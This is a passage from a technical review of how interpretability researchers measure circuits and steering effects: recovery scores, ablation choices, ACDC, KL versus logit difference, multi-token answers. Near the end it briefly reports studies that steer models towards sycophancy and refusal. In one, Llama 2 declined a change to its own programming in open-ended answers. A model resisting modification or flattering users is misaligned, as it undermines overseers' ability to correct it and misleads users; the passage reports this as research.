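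Recovery also depended on the prompts and the arithmetic. It was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, as in the usual example with John and Mary, than when it came second. It was also substantially higher when Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages than when they divided one mean by the other. The effect of this choice depends on small denominators, as the earlier toy case showed.

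Individual prompts varied even more. Several had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that the most extreme scores are mostly harmless. It measured how far a circuit's recovery was from 1 on individual prompts about subject–verb agreement, such as choosing a singular verb after "The book on the table". In GPT-2 small, one prompt had an error of 20 (2,000%), while most prompts with the same wording had low errors. The pattern remained when the researchers searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so it wasn't caused by an average circuit fitting some prompts badly.

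The largest relative errors occurred on prompts where the full model showed almost no effect, even though the error before division tended to be smaller on these prompts than elsewhere. We can therefore learn little about the circuit from a score of 20,000% on such a prompt. The paper also finds that when the model's effect is weak, the many minor connections outside the circuit account for a larger share of it, so a circuit of the same size recovers less. This may also explain some of the more ordinary variation. But a few tiny denominators can't produce a wide spread across the middle half of prompts, so Miller and colleagues' concern about typical prompts remains.

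More broadly, they argue that the ablation helps define the task. They recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the IOI circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for those who want only the choice between names. The metric has to fit the task too. Logit difference misses changes that affect both names equally, as patch C showed, so researchers who want to include the decision to output a name also need a metric that includes the other tokens.

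Some tiny transformers run a known program, so researchers know which connections are necessary. In one of them, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation preserves it, so the connection is unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues tested three search methods with resample ablation but judged the results against the zero-ablation circuit, and none of the methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuit instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

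### Summary scores over many circuit sizes

A search method usually produces a ranking from which researchers can take circuits of any size, so comparing methods requires a summary over sizes. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two. Let $f(s)$ be the recovery of a circuit containing a share $s$ of the model's components, after subtracting the fully ablated baseline. The two summaries are

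$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(s)\,ds, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(s)|\,ds.$$

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) rewards circuits that do the task well, including those that do it more strongly than the full model. CMD (integrated circuit–model distance) penalises any departure from the full model, so lower is better. A method whose circuits have a recovery of 1.5 at every size has a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. If the recovery is 0.9 at every size, the CPR is 0.9 and the CMD is 0.1. The first method therefore ranks higher on CPR, while the second ranks higher on CMD.

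CPR is therefore better for finding the components that most improve performance, and CMD for explaining the model. Leaving out negative components improves a circuit's CPR, but CMD penalises the resulting overshoot. If $f$ is a ratio of means, CMD can still miss errors that cancel. The circuit with logit differences of 6 and 0, for example, has $f=1$ and contributes nothing to CMD.

Both summaries also give little weight to small circuits, because they integrate over size on a linear scale. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare two curves for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. In the first, circuits recover the behaviour from the smallest sizes onward. The second stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the components, then overshoots. The second curve still scores better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94, where higher is better) and slightly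 better on CMD (about 0.05 against 0.06, where lower is better).

Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a circuit recognition score (CRS), which averages recovery over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and counts any value above 1 as 1. The early curve scores higher, 0.76 to 0.59. Favoring it suits the aim of finding a small circuit, but the cap removes the penalty for overshoot as well as the reward, so a circuit that omits every negative head can still get a perfect CRS. The cap also applies after averaging over prompts, so an overshoot on one prompt can still offset a failure on another.

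### Measuring what happens without the circuit

A faithful circuit may not be necessary, because other components can take over when it is disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also ablate the circuit itself and leave the rest of the model running. Their necessity score, which they call "kill", is

$$\mathrm{Kill} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{without circuit}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{all ablated}}},$$

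with each logit difference averaged over prompts. It is 0 if removing the circuit has no effect, and 1 if it does as much damage as ablating every candidate component.

If the components' effects added up, kill would equal recovery. Take the earlier example with contributions of 5 and −2, and assume full ablation gives a logit difference of 0. Keeping only the helpful heads raises the difference from 3 to 5, and removing them lowers it from 3 to −2, so a circuit of those heads scores 167% on both metrics. A gap between recovery and kill therefore indicates that components interact, for example because backup heads compensate.

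Ablating a circuit may also damage components that the model uses for everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this by ablating the same circuit on other tasks, and subtract the average damage:

$$\mathrm{Net} = \min(1, \mathrm{Kill}) - \operatorname{mean}_j\,\max(0, \mathrm{Kill}_j),$$

where $j$ runs over the other tasks. The cap at 1 gives no extra credit for doing more damage than a full ablation. The floor at 0 prevents an improvement on one task from offsetting harm to another. A circuit with a kill of 1.2 on IOI and 0.5, 0.3, 0 and −0.1 on four other tasks has a net score of $1 - 0.8/4 = 0.8$.

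Net partly protects against a weakness of logit difference. An ablation that breaks the model's output removes the preference between two names, which can look like a precise hit on the IOI circuit. But it would do the same on the other tasks, which would lower the net score. In Qwen3-1.7B, rankings from the gradient method EAP-IG (explained below) matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but their net score was negative on three because many of the same heads ranked near the top for every task.

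Methods tend to do well on the score that resembles their own training objective. JuntaLearner, from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, looks for sets of heads whose removal does the most damage, while Matryoshka Attribution looks for circuits that work when everything else is ablated. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the default version of JuntaLearner did better on kill in 12, and Matryoshka Attribution did better on faithfulness in 8. On MIB, Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but did far worse on CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also introduced kill and net, so JuntaLearner's lead on those scores is weak evidence that it is the better method overall. The reversals between existing scores such as CPR and CMD are more informative.

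### How ACDC removes connections

Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with every connection in the model and works backwards from the output:

1. At each component, it takes one incoming connection and temporarily replaces what that connection carries with its value from the corrupted run.
2. It measures how much this raises the KL divergence from the full model, compared with the circuit as it stood before the replacement.
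3. If the increase is less than a threshold $\tau$, it removes the connection permanently. Otherwise it restores it and moves on to the next one.

ACDC's threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but it doesn't limit the total increase. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a study of circuits for copying a repeated sequence, ACDC kept about 12% of the 11,467 connections in Pythia-160M at a threshold of 0.00063 nats. The final divergence was 0.28 nats, more than 400 times the threshold, because the small increases from about 10,000 removals added up.

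For small shifts, KL grows roughly with the square of the change in logit difference, so the order of removal matters. Suppose ten connections each add 0.1 to the logit difference, on a prompt where the full model finds the two answers equally likely. Removing the first raises KL by 0.00125, but removing the tenth after the other nine would raise it by 0.022, about 18 times as much. With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC would remove the first four and keep the other six, although all ten are equally important. If the objective were logit difference, each removal would lower it by 0.1, so the algorithm would keep all ten or none.

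Removing a connection can also decrease KL. If ACDC has already removed a helpful connection, removing a negative one may bring the output closer to the full model's. The algorithm then drops the negative connection whatever the threshold. This may be one reason negative heads are hard to find even with KL. At a threshold of 0.0575, Conmy and colleagues' IOI circuit contained nine heads, all from Wang and colleagues' circuit but none negative. The two negative name movers appeared at a threshold of 0.00398, together with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified.

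When the goal is a high logit difference, removing a negative connection always looks like an improvement. ACDC therefore found no negative name movers at any threshold with this objective.

### KL and task metrics as search objectives

Conmy and colleagues compared objectives by checking the circuits each one produced against circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. At each threshold, they counted how many of the known connections the search found and how many others it wrongly included. The area under the resulting curve summarises performance across all thresholds. A perfect search scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5. Their method of joining the points gives a low estimate of the area, so a search that yields few useful points can score below 0.5.

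The table gives the areas for connections, with corrupted activations replacing those of removed connections. The task metric is logit difference for IOI and docstring (predicting an argument name in a Python function's description), and probability difference for greater-than. Besides ACDC, the comparison includes subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and HISP, which ranks components by a gradient-based score.

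| Search method | Objective | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| ACDC | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.972 |
| Subnetwork probing | KL | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.937 |
| Subnetwork probing | Task metric | 0.707 | 0.812 | 0.942 |
| HISP | KL | 0.789 | 0.693 | 0.805 |
| HISP | Task metric | 0.836 | 0.706 | 0.821 |

With ACDC, KL works much better than the task metric on IOI and greater-than, and slightly better on docstring, although the paper's text reports the opposite for docstring. With subnetwork probing, KL is clearly better only on IOI. The case for KL is therefore strongest for ACDC, which removes parts of the model step by step and can keep making removals that improve an objective with no natural stopping point.

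Conmy and colleagues also tried a rule on IOI that removed a connection only if doing so changed the logit difference only slightly in either direction. This rule should protect negative components, but it did much worse than KL divergence and even worse than maximising logit difference. Missing negative components therefore can't be the only reason logit difference did poorly.

The circuits researchers found by hand are an imperfect standard. They may include unnecessary connections and omit important ones, and Miller and colleagues' toy example showed that a search can score badly because the standard assumes a different kind of ablation. Researchers found the IOI and docstring circuits mainly with logit difference, so the standard should, if anything, favour that metric, which makes KL divergence's success more impressive.

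A setting with a low area can still produce a good circuit at one threshold. Conmy and colleagues' best-known result on greater-than is a circuit of 68 connections, all of which earlier work had found by hand. ACDC found this circuit using the difference in probability as its objective, which had the lowest area in the table.

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) derives its use of KL from information theory. The method adds noise to all components at once and learns how much each can tolerate. The circuit should carry as much information as possible about the model's output, and the paper shows that lowering the KL divergence from the full model raises a lower bound on this information. This justifies KL if the goal is to explain the whole output. If the goal were to explain only the choice between two names, the same reasoning would lead to a KL restricted to those names.

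### Gradient methods and the flat point of KL

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for each connection, and GPT-2 small has about 33,000. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients instead. For a noising patch, the estimate is

$$(a_{\mathrm{co}} - a_{\mathrm{cl}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is an activation and $M$ the metric. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, and the formula extends it in a straight line to the corrupted value. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed in 2023, applies this to every connection with only two forward passes and one backward pass through the model.

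The gradient of KL divergence is zero at the clean run, so scores computed from it there would be 0 for every connection, however much damage removing the connection would do. One solution is to use logit difference, whose gradient at the clean run is generally not zero. Another is to take the gradient of KL at the corrupted run, though the estimate then reflects how the connection behaves in a corrupted context.

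EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, averages gradients along a path between the two inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* writes the score as

$$\frac{a_{\mathrm{cl}}-a_{\mathrm{co}}}{K}\cdot\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}, \qquad x^k = x_{\mathrm{co}} + \frac{k}{K}(x_{\mathrm{cl}}-x_{\mathrm{co}}).$$

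The sum starts at the corrupted input and stops one step before the clean one, so it excludes the point where the KL gradient is zero. Suppose there are two candidate answers, $K$ is 5, and the logit difference rises evenly from −3 towards 3. The slopes of KL with respect to the logit difference are then −0.91, −0.81, −0.60, −0.31 and −0.09, and their average is −0.54. A connection whose clean value raises the logit difference by 1 therefore scores −0.54 instead of 0, which correctly indicates that this value brings the output closer to the full model's.

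The scores still depend on the metric. In this example, KL gives the corrupted end of the path about ten times as much weight as the last point before the clean end, while logit difference weights every point equally. A connection that matters mainly when the prompt is nearly clean would therefore rank lower with KL, even if its total effect on the logit difference were the same.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says that Hanna and colleagues recommend KL as a metric, but reports numerical problems with KL in its own experiments. Neither point establishes which objective gives more faithful circuits with EAP-IG.

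The HISP rows in the table above are hard to interpret, although they appear to favour task metrics for gradient methods. Conmy and colleagues' formula for HISP takes the gradient at the clean run, where all KL scores should be zero, so the reported areas must depend on something else in the calculation. The areas are also almost identical when the ablation uses zeros instead of corrupted activations, even though this should change the scores.

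A gradient method can have a good average score and still fail to find a working circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance on MIB. But in the paper's own tests on Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. The paper explains that EAP-IG ranks connections independently, so the top-ranked ones may not form a path from input to output. The tasks and scores differ from MIB's, so these results don't directly contradict the benchmark.

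### Differences between metrics and differences between runs

The same search with the same metric can find different circuits on different samples of prompts, so a difference between the circuits found with KL and with logit difference isn't necessarily due to the metric. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* measures this variation by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and comparing the circuits found on each. It measures overlap as the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

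Part of this variation comes from the scoring formula. EAP-IG gives each gradient along the path the same weight, even where the activation hardly changes. The paper instead weights each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. The overlap between samples is then at least as high as with EAP-IG, and often higher, while recovery is similar.

Changing the wording of the prompts has a much larger effect than changing the metric. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fall into two groups. Circuits within each group overlap substantially, while circuits from different groups share almost no connections. Researchers who compare metrics on different mixtures of templates may therefore mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the metric.

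Circuits with different structures can also perform the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC with KL to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was to copy a rare, common or mid-frequency token from an earlier sequence. The circuits' structure varied with token frequency, but it also varied between repeated extractions for the same frequency. Each circuit worked broadly across the other conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

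The paper therefore describes the algorithm as sampling from a set of interchangeable circuits instead of finding a unique one. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The same tests detected the difference, so they aren't too weak to find one. But the copying task is narrow, and interchangeable circuits may be less common in more complicated behaviours.

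Comparing lists of connections is therefore a poor way to judge the effect of a metric. A better comparison would run each objective on several samples, check whether circuits from different objectives overlap less than circuits from the same objective, and then score all the circuits on both metrics at the same circuit size. Conmy and colleagues report a single area for each combination of method, objective and task, with no measure of spread, so the difference of 0.01 on docstring is too small to interpret. ACDC's gaps of 0.28 on IOI and 0.39 on greater-than are much larger, and the overshoot and loss of negative components could plausibly explain them, but how they compare with run-to-run noise is unknown.

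Their docstring results include a small example of circuits scored on both metrics. The last column, recovery, is the circuit's mean logit difference divided by the full model's.

| Circuit | Connections | KL (nats) | Mean logit difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 | 100% |
| ACDC with KL, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 121% |
| ACDC with logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 67% |
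| Handmade, all connections between 8 heads | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 | −129% |
| Handmade, specific connections | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 | −333% |
| ACDC with KL, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 | −354% |

KL and logit difference rank the five circuits in the same order. The recovery percentages look extreme mainly because the full model's logit difference is only 0.48, but a negative percentage means that, on average, the circuit gives a wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. The high-threshold KL circuit closely resembles the handmade one in its connections, so it reconstructs earlier work well, but both reproduce the model poorly. The circuit that ACDC found with logit difference has a lower KL than the smaller of the two KL circuits, but almost three times as many connections. The threshold, which sets the circuit's size, may therefore matter more here than the objective.

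## Answers that are not one pair of tokens

Most of the experiments so far compare one correct token with one wrong one, but many behaviours don't fit this pattern. A prompt may have dozens of correct next tokens, or an answer several tokens long, and a request for advice has no single correct answer.

### Sets of correct answers

In the greater-than task, any two-digit number above 32 correctly completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, scored the model by the total probability of the years after the start year minus that of the other years. Over 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%. The circuit they found averaged 72.7% when the rest of the model received sentences whose start year ended in 01.

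A model that always answered 99 would score 100% on this measure without comparing years, so Hanna and colleagues added "cutoff sharpness", the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. Such a model would score 0 on nearly every prompt. GPT-2 small averaged 6% and the circuit 8%, so the circuit scores higher than the full model on cutoff sharpness but lower on the first measure.

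The logit difference can also be extended to sets, in two ways. Let $A$ be the set of correct tokens and $B$ the set of wrong ones. The three candidates are

$$\text{probability difference} = P(A) - P(B),$$

$$\text{average logit difference} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A} z_a - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B} z_b,$$

$$\text{set log-odds} = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \ln\sum_{a\in A} e^{z_a} - \ln\sum_{b\in B} e^{z_b}.$$

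The second and third both reduce to the ordinary logit difference when each set has one token, but they can move in opposite directions when the sets have more. Suppose the start year is 32 and there are only six candidate years. The wrong ones (10, 20 and 30) each have a logit of 2, and the correct ones are 40, 45 and 99.

| Run | Logits of 40, 45 and 99 | Probability difference | Average logit difference | Set log-odds |
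|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 3, −3 | 0.54 | −0.67 | 1.22 |
| G: 40 raised by 1, 99 lowered by 4 | 5, 3, −7 | 0.77 | −1.67 | 2.03 |
| H: 40 lowered by 1, 99 raised by 4 | 3, 3, 1 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Patch G makes a correct answer more likely and patch H makes one less likely, but the average logit difference is higher for H. It is also negative for the original run, although the model puts 77% of its probability on correct years. This happens because the average weights 99 and 40 equally, even though 99 holds less than a thousandth of the correct years' probability. Head 6.1 in Zhang and Nanda's greater-than experiment may be a real example of this problem.

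For a small change, a component's effect on the set log-odds is also an average of its effects on individual logits, but each token is weighted by its share of its set's probability. These weights change from run to run, so the set log-odds don't split exactly into one contribution per component. The average logit difference has fixed weights and does split exactly, which makes it suitable for direct logit attribution if the sets contain only tokens that the model might plausibly produce.

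Some studies add up the logits instead of averaging them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes this as a common choice for subject–verb agreement, where the metric is the sum of the logits of all singular verbs minus the sum for all plural verbs. If the two sets differ in size, adding the same constant to every logit changes the metric but not the model's predictions. For a start year of 32, there are 67 correct endings and 33 wrong ones, so adding 1 to every logit raises the difference of sums by 34 but leaves the difference of averages unchanged.

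Probability difference and set log-odds always have the same sign, but they can give different values for how much of the model's score a circuit preserves, because probability saturates. If the two sets hold all the probability and we treat Hanna and colleagues' averages as values for a single prompt, the full model's probability difference of 81.7% corresponds to log-odds of 2.30, and the circuit's 72.7% to 1.84. The circuit then retains 89% of the full model's score by probability difference but only 80% by log-odds. Like logit difference, log-odds do not change when the logits of all years fall equally.

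The effect of an intervention on the probability difference also depends on the prompt's original start year. If the start year were replaced with one ending in 01 and the model spread its probability evenly over the years 02 to 99, the probability difference would be 0.82 for an original start year ending in 10 and −0.82 for one ending in 90. Replacing the start year with 01 can therefore lower the score very little on prompts with early years, so the average drop over all prompts comes mostly from those with later years.

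Bian and colleagues minimised KL divergence in their search for a greater-than circuit. This metric doesn't require sorting answers into correct and incorrect sets, but it also measures shifts in probability within each set. If a circuit's top answer is 1740 and the full model's is 1735, KL divergence rises even though both answers are correct.

### Answers several tokens long

For an answer with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the usual score is the log-probability of the whole sequence,

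$$\ln P(c_1,\dots,c_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(c_i \mid \text{prompt}, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}).$$

When an answer has several tokens, the researcher appends it to the prompt, runs the model once, and sums the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. Subtracting the same sum for a wrong answer gives a counterpart of the logit difference. Raw logits aren't enough here because the two answers give the model different contexts after the first token, so their softmax denominators don't cancel.

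Each token adds a zero or negative term to an answer's total log probability, so longer answers tend to score lower. Suppose the correct answer has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and the wrong answer has one token with a probability of 0.1. The totals are −2.77 for the correct answer and −2.30 for the wrong one, so the wrong answer scores higher. Averaging per token gives −0.69 and −2.30, so the correct answer scores higher.

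The sum better shows which exact text the model is more likely to write, since the correct answer has a probability of 0.06 and the wrong one 0.1. Averaging can also raise an answer's score when likely tokens are added to the end. If the wrong answer continues with four more tokens that each have a probability of 0.9, its average rises from −2.30 to −0.54 and exceeds the correct answer's, although the longer text is less likely than the original.

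A patching effect compares the same text in two runs, so a length penalty present in both cancels. But the effect of the patch itself can still grow with length. If a patch does general damage that lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1, a four-token answer loses 0.4 and a one-token answer loses 0.1. The four-token answer drops by 0.3 relative to the one-token answer, even though the patch has no effect specific to either. Choosing answers with equal numbers of tokens avoids most of this problem.

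Scoring only the first token is simpler, but it can give the wrong ranking. Suppose a model's first token is "New" with probability 0.6 and "Paris" with probability 0.35, and that after "New", "York" and "Delhi" have a probability of 0.5 each. Scoring the first token ranks "New York" above "Paris", even though the full answer "New York" has a probability of only 0.3. A first-token metric also can't detect a component that only affects whether "York" or "Delhi" follows "New".

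GPT-2's tokeniser turns "1700" into one token but splits less common years in two. The model can predict "00" after "17", but that pair of tokens never occurs in ordinary text, so Hanna and colleagues excluded years that form a single token. Other tasks need the same check, because the score for a token sequence absent from the training data is weak evidence about the answer it spells.

### Changes over a whole text

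When a model writes several sentences, a researcher can keep the text from the clean run fixed, feed it to the model with the intervention in place, and compute the KL divergence at every token. For texts $c$ sampled from the clean model, the expected sum of these divergences is exactly the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim P_{\mathrm{cl}}} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{cl}}(\cdot\mid c_{<t})\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{pt}}(\cdot\mid c_{<t})\big),$$

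where $c_{<t}$ is the prompt and the text before token $t$.

The sum of the KL divergences at each token grows with the length of the text. An average per token allows comparisons between texts of different lengths, but it makes changes at a few decisive words harder to see. If an intervention changes one word in a 200-token answer from "safe" to "unsafe", with a divergence of 2 nats there and none elsewhere, the average is 0.01 nats. An intervention that slightly changes the choice of synonyms at every token could have the same average and sum.

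Scoring a fixed text also misses effects that build up across sentences. Even if the intervention would have led the model to write a different second sentence, the third sentence is still scored as a continuation of the original second one. The alternative is to let the model write new text and judge the result, which includes these effects but adds sampling noise. With 100 samples, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is too large to detect the effect of most single attention heads.

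In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used both approaches to find which sentences matter in a model's written reasoning. They studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

The fixed-text measure blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and computes the KL divergence at each later token. It then averages the logarithm of the divergence over the tokens of each later sentence. The logarithm prevents one token from dominating, but it gives a lot of influence to tokens that hardly change. For two tokens with divergences of 1 and 0.0001, the ordinary average is about 0.5, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.01. Rounding errors in very small KL values could therefore matter here, though they rarely matter in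 an ordinary average.

For comparison, they resampled the reasoning, generating 100 continuations that kept a given sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they counted only continuations that replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. They then measured how much the sentence changed the probability that a later sentence with a similar meaning would appear.

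The two measures correlated positively in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial because resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Blocking attention is meant to isolate a sentence's direct effect, while resampling includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training. The correlation suggests that the two measures share some signal, but it is too low for one to replace the other.

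Bogdan and colleagues also found that KL divergence can rank sentences differently depending on when the model has to answer. They interrupted the reasoning after each sentence, made the model give a final answer immediately, and repeated this 100 times. They then measured the KL divergence between the answers before and after the sentence. By this measure, sentences that carry out calculations mattered most. When they let the model finish its reasoning instead, sentences that make plans or express doubt mattered more than calculations.

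In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning initially leads towards 20, but the correct answer is 19. The thirteenth sentence is a plan to convert the number to decimal, and far more of the resampled continuations reach the right answer after it. Forcing an immediate answer does not show this sentence's effect, because the plan helps only once the model has done the conversion.

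### Answer tokens and generated behaviour

Research on steering vectors tests more directly whether token scores predict what a model writes. A common method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), computes the average difference between a model's activations on answers that show a behaviour and on answers that don't. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations should make the behaviour more likely.

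In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with two options, A and B. They measured the logit difference between the letter that matched the target behaviour and the other letter at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They called the slope of the best-fitting line the model's "steerability".

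The slope varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. In several sets, the vector pushed the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. In many sets, much of the variation depended on whether A or B stood for the behaviour, even though the researchers had balanced the letters when they computed the vectors. The logit difference therefore partly reflects how easily the model shifts between letters.

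Tan and colleagues did not test whether these scores correlate with results in free text. They relied on earlier findings that the two generally correlate, and that a response beginning with A or B usually continues consistently with that option. The second finding supports using the metric for multiple-choice responses, but it provides little evidence about prompts that offer no options.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards accepting changes to its own programming. When they asked about adopting a more formal tone and gave two options, the model chose to authorise the change. When they asked the same question without options, it declined. This is only one prompt, but it shows that a model can choose the intended answer letter without showing the intended behaviour in an open-ended answer.

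Steering can also change the token probabilities without changing the sampled answer. In another example, the model had to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. Before steering towards short-term thinking, none of the ten most likely words at the decisive point favoured the car now, and the most likely word, "option", could have led to either choice. After steering, the sampled answer was still to wait. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and the words among the top ten that favoured the car now had a total of about 0.56, so another sample could easily have chosen it. Scoring a single pair of tokens would have missed much of this change.

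Pres and colleagues scored complete answers without having the tested model generate them. For each behaviour, GPT-4 wrote a pair of answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts, one that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. The researchers compared each answer's rescaled log-likelihood with and without steering. They focused on the answers where the unsteered model least favoured the behaviour, and reported results for the two kinds of answer separately.

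This separation matters for short-term thinking. On the quarter of answers where the unsteered model was furthest from the behaviour, steering lowered the score of the unwanted answers by 0.05 but also lowered the score of the wanted answers by 0.02. Reporting only the difference between the two scores would have made this look like a success, as logit difference does when a patch only lowers the foil's logit. The paper acknowledges that Llama might never write the answers that GPT-4 wrote, so a change in their likelihood may not show in the text Llama generates.

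More recent comparisons show that the preference for a letter can overstate or understate the effect on generated text. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published CAA vectors on two models, with three language models rating the generated text. Steering towards refusal greatly increased the preference for the matching letter but had no clear effect on the text's rating (−0.13, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18). Steering towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, didn't increase the preference for the matching letter but raised the text's rating by 1.11. Both measures increased only for hallucination. The ratings correlated at 0.93 with human scores on 180 responses, so unreliable judges probably don't explain the mismatch.

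*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also reports that steering carries over to free text for sycophancy but not reliably for other behaviours.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Not steered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering in either direction lowered refusal and raised hallucination. Steering may have damaged the model's output in general, but the averages alone can't establish this. Some steered responses were still unfinished at the limit of 4,096 tokens. The researchers removed 12 of 288 sets of matched responses for this reason, all from Llama 3.1. A score based on the first answer token can't detect this kind of failure, and neither can the averages in the table, which exclude those sets.

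Many steering studies now judge generated text directly. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) does so because steering has to last through a whole response in practical use. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) also relies mainly on a language model's ratings, but adds a multiple-choice test that compares the logits of the answer letters. Its steering method beat the unsteered model on this test too, so the paper's positive results don't depend entirely on the judge. Token scores are a sensible check here because a biased judge can't affect them, but they can't show that a behaviour appears in the text the model generates.
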